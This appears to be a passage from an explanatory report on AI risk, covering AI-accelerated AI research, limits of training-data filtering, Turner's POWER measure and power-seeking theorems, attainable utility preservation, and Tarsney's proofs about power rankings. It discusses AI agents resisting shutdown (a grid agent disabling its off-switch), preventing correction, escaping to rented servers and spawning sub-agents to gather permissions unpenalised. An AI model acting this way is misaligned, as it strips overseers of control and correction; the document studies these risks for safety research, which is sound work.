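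A component test can also make a chain look harder than it is. A model must pass the identity check to open a bank account itself, but it may not need an account if it can earn and spend cryptocurrency, and it might find a person willing to open one for it. A fault tree contains only the routes its designers thought of, so failure on one branch is weaker evidence that a system can't complete the chain if it could find another route.

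The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 35% chance of completing the chain would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 99% of the time. Companies run their models far more than ten times, and one lasting copy might be enough to cause trouble. The developer's best hope is to notice an early failed attempt and stop the rest.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Bostrom and Omohundro wrote about a system improving itself. In practice, AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, and researchers try to measure how much this speeds up progress. When AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

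Public benchmarks cover only part of AI research. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. But reproducing a result requires no new idea, and automatic marking can overstate a model's ability. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes it checked that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

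AI companies can measure their own research more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models efficiently. A project that needed one task of each type would succeed without help only about 7% of the time, if the three were independent and nobody retried anything. OpenAI concludes that people remain a core part of its research.

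Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in how Claude judges such work could affect the result. The share also doesn't measure speed. If Claude led a quarter of the work but did it no faster than staff had, Anthropic would progress no faster than before.

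Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so nobody takes this to mean eight times as much research. Still, in a note on METR's site, Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, AI coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, so the real gain is smaller if agents write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

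Companies also survey their staff, which is easy but unreliable. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic's argument left out an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up research long before it can do all the research itself.

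### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then looked for that intermediate case. It investigated Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's list of evidence, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of code, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

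METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

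A faster rise could have causes other than AI assistance, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, wasn't one of them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, although there were signs that they would soon matter more.

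Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. Both figures could still be correct. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work behind a new model and doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The work then takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5), so the pace of progress only doubles.

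Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and that for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. An outsider who follows only released models would therefore see the acceleration late. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

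There are good reasons to doubt the exact number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. The hardest problem for outsiders is that Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

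Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement on much of this. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to thezvi, its researchers hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

Forecasting from the result is riskier. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data, or algorithms that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A doubling of pace while people direct the research also gives little indication of when a system could do the research without them.

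A company's speed-up also doesn't show what a model could do for itself. Claude improves its successors with the help of Anthropic's staff, data, and data centres, which are affordances in the earlier sense. A copy that escaped to a few rented servers would have the same research skills but almost none of those resources. It would have to acquire them first, which is one reason to measure resource acquisition and research ability together.

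### Why developers can't simply remove these abilities

A developer might prefer a model that never learned a dangerous ability. This seems possible for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce language models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with the relevant documents filtered out.

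The filter began with a list of specialist terms. The strong version removed every document that contained two or more of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller set for the final phase. In a more selective version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final-phase set and put back those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

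The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, in which they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models' resistance is a strong result for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

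Filtering has limits even in biology. The models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge related to the danger rather than the ability to act on it. The filtered models also answered well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the question, so filtering did not stop them from using information they were given. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

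Self-replication is a much worse target for data filtering than dangerous pathogens are. Documents about dangerous pathogens have an unusual vocabulary, and a model can be useful to most people without being trained on them. The abilities in RepliBench consist largely of ordinary coding, purchasing, and planning. Engineers ask AI agents to rent servers, install software on them, and check that it is still running the next day, and these are several of the steps that replication requires. A filter that removed every document about servers, accounts, and payments would remove much of what makes a model worth paying for. If it removed only documents about AI systems copying themselves, the model could still work out the steps from its training on how to move other large programs.

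The same is true of AI research. Finding errors in training code takes largely the same skill as finding errors in other code, and an agent can look up most of the missing details in public manuals. O'Brien and colleagues' finding about supplied text suggests that access to such manuals would undo much of a filter's effect.

Some components have fewer legitimate uses, such as forging an identity document. A developer could filter material about forgery out of the training data or train the model to refuse. Refusal training does not remove the ability, however, and AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

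Developers and others can still control what a model has access to. A company can withhold payment details, limit network connections, and keep the weights where its agents can't reach them. A bank's identity check also works without any change to the model, because the bank decides who gets an account. But the check depends on detecting forgeries, and AISI expected models to get substantially better at passing such checks as image generators improved.

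## Power as average achievable reward, and a training penalty built on it

A developer who limits a model's access limits its power, and would like to know how much power each permission adds. Capability scores don't measure this, because the log-tidying agent gets the same score with or without administrator rights. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring power as how well an agent could do, on average, at a wide range of goals. They also proved that, under certain conditions, most goals favour keeping options open. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines this work with a training penalty that discourages an agent from changing its own ability to pursue other goals.

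### Averaging over goals

The measure applies to a Markov decision process, a model of decision-making that specifies states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. Suppose a server can be untidy or tidy. When the agent compresses the logs, the untidy server becomes tidy 90% of the time and otherwise stays untidy. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the tidy state and 0 for each step in the untidy state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible on average.

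Later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full amount, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. Staying in the tidy state forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The untidy state is worth about 8.9, because the agent needs at least one step to leave it. These totals are the states' optimal values for this reward function.

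An optimal value describes how well an agent can do at one goal. To cover many goals, Turner and colleagues choose a probability distribution over reward functions and average the optimal value over it. Two corrections turn this average into POWER, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for that function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward.

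The factor in front turns the total reward into an average per step. After the subtraction, the remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by it keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards, so an agent doesn't seem more powerful merely because it gives more weight to future rewards.

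### Three states worked through

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with three states. Each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

At the Dead End, the agent can only stay where it is. It gets the same random reward at every step, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. At the Fork, the agent can stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there forever. An optimal agent picks the state with the higher reward, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

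At the Shuttle, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back from each visit. The reward is x at the Shuttle and y at the neighbouring state. If x is higher, the agent stays and gets x at every step. If y is higher, it alternates between the two states, and the discounted average of its rewards is (y + γx)/(1 + γ). In both cases, the discounted average equals (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). On average, max(x, y) is 2/3 and x is 1/2, so the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

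| State | POWER at γ = 0.1 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead End | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shuttle | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Fork | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An impatient agent at the Shuttle cares mostly about the next step, when it can choose between two states, so its POWER is close to what it would be at the Fork. A patient agent also gives weight to the steps it must take to come back.

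Changing the discount rate doesn't alter the ranking in this example, but it can reverse the ranking in others. Suppose that in a Market, the agent chooses among three states for one step and then always ends up in the same final state. In a Corridor, the agent has no choice for one step and then makes a lasting choice between two states. With the same kind of random rewards, the Market has a POWER of 0.73 at γ = 0.1 and the Corridor has 0.52. At γ = 0.9, the Market has 0.53 and the Corridor has 0.65. They are equal at γ = 0.6. Anyone who uses POWER to compare two sets of permissions therefore has to decide how far ahead the agent looks.

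The distribution of rewards matters even more. If the only reward function considered gives a reward of 1 at the Dead End and 0 elsewhere, the Dead End has the highest possible POWER. Independent random rewards avoid favouring any state, but they make the result depend on how someone divides the world into states. If a programmer splits the Dead End into two states, lamp on and lamp off, and lets the agent choose between them, the Dead End's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even if nobody cares about the lamp.

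This brings back the problem of counting harmless choices. With n lasting outcomes to choose from and independent uniform rewards, POWER is n/(n + 1). Suppose each command an account can run leads to its own lasting outcome. An account with 500 harmless commands would get 0.998, while an account with ten commands, one of which creates new logins, would get 0.909. A server administrator would rank the second account higher, but for POWER to do the same, someone has to build into the reward distribution the judgement that a new login matters more than a renamed file.

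Still, POWER accounts for whether a change can be reversed, which a simple count of options does not. If an agent can reliably move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a patient agent with γ = 0.99. Such an agent loses almost no POWER by giving up administrator rights that it can take back at once, but it may lose a great deal if nobody will ever restore them.

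A more awkward result is that POWER counts what an optimal policy would achieve, even if the agent couldn't find that policy. Some policy types the correct administrator password on the first try, so an agent with an ordinary account and a login screen would have nearly as much POWER as an administrator. Turner and colleagues make the same point about lottery tickets. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but nobody would say that the person choosing has the power to win. They suggest a version of the measure that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. In one of their examples, a state has an astronomical number of buttons, two of which lead to two special outcomes while the rest all lead to the same ordinary one. With uniform rewards, the state's POWER is 3/4 for an agent that knows what every button does, but only 1/2 for one that will never find the special two.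 This version is closer to the everyday idea of power, which depends on ability as well as situation, but it requires knowing how well the agent would do at every goal in the distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

POWER describes a situation, while the main theorem of Turner and colleagues is about what an optimal agent would do. The theorem applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). That average depends only on where the agent ends up, either in one state it never leaves or in a cycle it repeats.

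Suppose the agent can reach two groups of these long-run outcomes, Large and Small. The theorem requires a symmetry between them, meaning that some way of swapping pairs of states turns each outcome in Small into a different outcome in Large. It also requires that any other outcomes that could be best involve none of the states used by Large and Small, so that the swap doesn't affect them. If both conditions hold, at least as many reward functions favour Large as favour Small.

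The count compares rearrangements of a single reward function. With three lasting outcomes (shutdown, X and Y) and rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, and X or Y gets it in the other four. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with X's makes X best instead, so shutdown can't be best in more arrangements than X. This holds for any starting rewards, so the theorem doesn't depend on a particular distribution of rewards. With 1,000 alternatives to shutdown and no tied rewards, shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

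The theorem also covers any single resting place. A robot that maximises average reward tends not to idle forever at one particular spot on the floor, though it may well pass over that spot. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave it, so a robot that prefers to end up elsewhere has to avoid shutdown completely. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts kill the player. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a ghost that would end the game immediately, because avoiding it leaves many other endings available. Some of those endings are later deaths, so the result doesn't mean that an optimal player tries to live forever.

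The theorem counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but developers don't choose rewards that way. Shuffling the reward for tidy logs across all the states of a server would mostly produce goals that no one would set, such as keeping three unrelated files in a certain order. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true, but their theorem doesn't show it.

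An optimal agent does not always move towards the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a case with two possible moves, one to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The move towards less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3. The high-POWER state gives access to every lasting outcome that would be worth choosing from the other state, plus one more, but for most goals it is a detour. No complete ranking of situations by power can avoid mistakes of this kind.

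*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that theorems like this one can't support the conclusions people most want to draw. Power may help with a wide range of goals even if a wide range of agents don't pursue it. Agents that do pursue power may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

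A defender of the theorem can accept all of this. Thorstad's scruples are part of what he values, so he has one of the minority of reward functions under which robbing the bank is not optimal. The dispute is over which reward functions, if any, describe the systems that developers train. Thorstad expects training on very broad data to narrow the ways goals can go wrong. He also reports that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give every human tumours to speed up cancer research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That answer is weak evidence of how the model would act, but Thorstad is right that counting possible goals is not enough without an argument about which ones are likely.

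The theorem also doesn't address harm to others. An agent that keeps its own options open may or may not reduce anyone else's, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when it would. They conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but haven't proved it. Their proofs also assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe.

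### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are seldom optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a fixed rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such rearrangements, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

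In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (ghost, apple and cherry), n is 2, because for every utility function that makes the ghost the best ending, two rearrangements of it make a fruit the best. An agent that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. An agent that picks an ending at random counts as retargetable, and it survives two times out of three. This agent "tends to seek power" only in the sense that more of the endings involve survival.

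The result also depends on whether the settings attach rewards to single actions or to final outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless they immediately go down a ladder. If the settings attach rewards to single actions, most settings favour one of the four actions that lead to death. If they attach rewards to final outcomes, most favour going down, because nearly all the outcomes require staying alive. To use the theorem, one therefore has to know whether an agent's goals concern its actions or their consequences.

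Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the training process, which may be retargetable, from the policy it produces, which may seek power. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards placed outside that room can't affect what it learns, so it isn't retargetable away from the room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, can reach far more of the game, and swapping the reward for a key with the reward for a sword could send its agent somewhere else. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, and therefore to produce policies that seek power under most reward settings.

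That expectation is plausible, but much of the argument for it is informal, and they label part of it as speculation. They don't see how to apply their theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They also list cases in which the result isn't concerning, such as an AI system whose goals match human interests or one that can't be retargeted.

A deeper problem is that a trained network needn't pursue the reward it was trained on. Rewards determine how the network's parameters change during training. Its behavior in a new situation then depends on what it has learned, which may not be to seek reward at all. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the policies that training would produce. Even if most possible policies sought power, training might not produce one that does. The great majority of functions that fit a network's training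 data fail on new data, yet trained networks routinely succeed on new data because training doesn't pick among functions at random.

Turner became one of the sharper critics of how people used his result. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he already doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about making advanced AI systems safe. He later came to regard optimal policies as a misleading guide to trained systems. He also rejected arguments that training will probably produce a certain kind of goal because that kind is the most numerous among possible AI goals. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose by comparing outcomes. Researchers have to study a given language model to find out how far that description fits it.

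### Attainable utility preservation

The penalty in Turner's dissertation, attainable utility preservation (AUP), came from a more practical worry. A developer who rewards a robot for crossing a room might forget to mention the vase in the way. Listing everything the robot shouldn't break is hopeless, but most damage has something in common, which is that it changes how well the robot could pursue other goals. AUP therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing its prospects at them:

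penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for an auxiliary goal by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The scale is usually the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, and λ sets how strict the penalty is.

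Suppose the log agent has three auxiliary goals, with values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Deleting last week's records would change these to 9, 6 and 1, a total change of 4, or 0.2 after dividing by the scale of 20. Creating an extra login would raise them to 14, 9 and 7, a total change of 10, or 0.5 after scaling. With λ at 0.67, the penalty would subtract 0.13 from the agent's reward for deleting the records and 0.34 for creating the login. Because the penalty applies to gains as well as losses, a method for avoiding accidents also discourages power-seeking.

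Turner tested the method in five small grid games, each with one behavior the agent was meant to avoid. The agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet from reaching a person. He used 30 auxiliary reward functions with random values. The penalty worked even though none of them described the side effect, and in the crate game about five were enough. This is probably because most goals have something in common, so a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many of them.

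| Version of the agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Comparison with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
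| No looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures show that the agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which it compares the results of its action. An agent that compares everything with the starting state has a reason to prevent any change, so it stops the pallet. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it had never acted collects its reward for saving the vase, then puts the vase back on the belt to be destroyed, because the vase would have been destroyed in that world. The full version compares acting with doing nothing at each step, which removes both incentives.

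Penalising only losses fails for a different reason. An agent that avoids being switched off loses nothing, so it gets no penalty for disabling the switch. The version that doesn't look ahead also disables the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent has two steps before shutdown. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so waiting looks almost as good for that goal as acting. The penalty for disabling the switch is then only 1. At Turner's discount rate of 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. The full version gets this right by simulating several steps of doing nothing, using a perfect model of the game.

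λ also has to be set carefully. In these games, reaching the goal ended the episode and with it any chance to pursue the auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore carried a penalty equal to the whole scale, which made the adjusted reward 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

Another weakness is that the formula measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the log agent starts a second agent and tells it to gather as many permissions as the job could need, while keeping the first agent's auxiliary values exactly what they would have been otherwise. Starting the second agent might carry a small penalty, but the second agent could then change a great deal without affecting those values. Penalising the creation of other agents would require a definition of an agent, and a scheduled program or a request to a colleague might have the same effect as creating one.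 Turner also notes that an agent's distant effects on the world may not show up in its auxiliary values.

Turner later connected the penalty with POWER. He imagined a person who reveals the true goal after a delay, with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, the agent does best by balancing the reward it expects against its ability to pursue whatever goal it eventually hears. In one form of this result, the weight on that ability is p/(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p does. The formula therefore implies that agents should be less cautious when they expect correction to come later. This is consistent with Turner's related result that an agent that will never hear the true goal can do no better than maximise the reward it expects. However, Turner mistakenly writes that the weight grows without limit as p approaches zero, and concludes that agents should be more cautious when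 they expect later correction.

He also warns that an agent in this position might preserve its ability to pursue future goals by preventing people from correcting it. POWER alone doesn't distinguish an agent that remains useful to its owner from one that evades its owner's control.

Turner tested the agents by giving them a new goal after ten steps, using 1,000 random goals. In the crate game, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary one on 78% of them. In the game with the person, it did better on only 49%, so its advantage there came from large wins on a minority of goals. He doesn't know why the two games differ.

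### Results in a larger game

SafeLife, a game built on John Conway's Game of Life, has billions of states, compared with dozens in the grid games. Patterns of living cells grow, move and die by fixed rules, and the agent earns rewards for making or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for leaving green patterns alone, so damage to them measures its side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley, who built the game, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP would need further research before it could work in worlds this large and changeable.

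*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which became a chapter of Turner's dissertation, describes that research. Random auxiliary goals of the earlier kind would have been too hard to learn, so the auxiliary reward came from a neural network. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learned from the agent's observations to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward and, on most tasks, about 3.9 million more training on the real task with the penalty.

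| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. A simpler method, which penalised every difference from the starting grid, caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that method usually earned no reward, because the grid kept changing whatever the agent did.

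Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the grid games, but in SafeLife one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner says he doesn't know why. As he raised λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. The comparison used the levels the agents had trained on, so the table doesn't show how they would behave in unfamiliar ones. The penalty also had no effect on damage done while the agent was still learning.

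In the AXRP interview, Turner added that the approach doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to learn the goal that its training rewarded. If a network learns a different goal, an extra term in the reward function may not restrain it.

### Why a language model's surroundings are out of reach

To calculate POWER for a frontier language model with real tools, a researcher would need a list of the possible states of its environment, the probabilities of moving between them, and the best policy for each of many reward functions. A server with 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has about 10³⁰¹ states. Turner and colleagues' published program for calculating POWER handles small deterministic worlds. Turner returned to the grid games for his later tests of AUP because SafeLife was far too large for exact methods, and SafeLife is much simpler than a company's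 computer network.

In the real world, the transition probabilities also depend on how people react. Whether an extra login gives the log agent lasting power depends on whether an administrator will notice it next week, and the agent has only some of the information that would help it predict this. A researcher could instead try to estimate POWER by giving the model many different goals and measuring how well it does at each. But the estimate would depend on which goals were chosen, how willing the model was to pursue them, and whether the test environment was realistic enough to be informative. The environment would also have to be isolated enough to be safe.

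AUP avoids listing every state. But to apply it to a system whose actions are pieces of text and commands to other programs, a developer would have to choose auxiliary goals, then train a network to predict how well the model could pursue each one. The penalty also requires a prediction of what would happen if the model did nothing. In a grid game, doing nothing leaves the agent where it is. But a model that stops halfway through moving a database may cause more damage than one that finishes, so the developer would first have to decide what counts as a safe way to do nothing.

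A small hand-built model is more practical. A company could describe a server with 20 states, calculate an agent's POWER with and without administrator rights, and see which permissions make irreversible outcomes possible. The numbers would depend on the states and goals the company included, but the comparison could still help it decide which rights to grant for an hour and which to withhold.

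## Why no complete ranking of situations by power predicts choices

POWER gives every situation a number, so it can rank any two of them. A company comparing sets of permissions would like such a ranking to predict which sets an AI agent will try to get, even when nobody knows the agent's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no complete ranking can do this. Some partial rankings can, but they often can't rank two options when each offers something the other lacks.

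### Decision trees and random agents

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices, others depend on chance, and every path ends in a final outcome. Suppose the log-tidying agent can run a quick script or a careful one. The quick script leaves the server tidy 80% of the time and destroys some records the other 20%. The careful script leaves it tidy 90% of the time and untidy the other 10%. Each script leads to a lottery, a set of probabilities over the final outcomes. The agent could also toss a coin to choose between the scripts, which would give an 85% chance of a tidy server, a 10% chance of lost records and a 5% chance of an untidy server.

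On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Much of the paper is about what "wider" should mean.

The agent's goals are given by a utility between 0 and 1 for each final outcome, and it always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility. Turner and colleagues assumed that an agent adds up rewards step by step, whereas here only the final outcome counts, so the results cover more kinds of goal. They still assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that enough optimisation will make any agent behave that way.

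Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a random agent, which draws its utilities from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping utilities between outcomes must give an equally likely set of goals. Second, the distribution must give some probability to every region of possible utilities, so that it rules out no kind of goal. Third, the probability that all outcomes have the same utility must be zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goals. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

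A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two of them is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

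### Four power relations

Tarsney defines four ways position X can give an agent more power than position Y and proves how strongly each one predicts choices.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, with room to shift probability in every direction | Absolute |
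| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after someone relabels the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after someone relabels the outcomes | Strict |

Suppose Y always leads to outcome A, while X lets the agent choose A or B. This is a case of inclusion. A random agent that prefers B chooses X. One that prefers A can get it from either X or Y, so it picks between them at random. If A and B are never worth exactly the same, a random agent chooses X three times in four.

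When interiority holds, the agent can improve on Y whatever its goals are. Suppose Y gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance, while X lets the agent choose any lottery that gives each outcome at least a 20% chance. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it always chooses X.

The permuted relations don't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. If Y leads to a lasting login and X leads to either a tidy server or a faster one, X offers more than Y once we relabel the login as a tidy server. But extra options don't always attract more agents. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down allows a choice between chances of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the up lottery matches the first of these,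 so down offers everything up does plus one more lottery. Yet agents go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if they prefer 2 to 1. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it, so the odds of going up or down stay even.

Permuted interiority rules such cases out. Suppose Y gives A a 60% chance and B and C 20% each, while X gives B a 60% chance and A and C 20% each, but also lets the agent adjust these chances slightly in any direction. An agent that strongly prefers A still takes Y, so agents don't all converge on X. But agents that prefer A and agents that prefer B are equally common, and those nearly indifferent between A and B take X for its flexibility, so more agents choose X than Y.

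One objection is that these results are true almost by definition. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) argues that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, then power is useful only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney concedes that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary. The results still have consequences, because an agent that gains from a stronger position will accept some risk to reach it. Suppose the agent with a one-third chance of each of three outcomes can reach the more flexible position only by risking an outcome worth 0. If it likes just one of the three outcomes, reaching that position would raise its expected utility from 1/3 to 0.6, so it would accept any risk below 44%. If it dislikes just one, its expected utility would rise from 2/3 to 0.8, so it would accept any risk below 17%.

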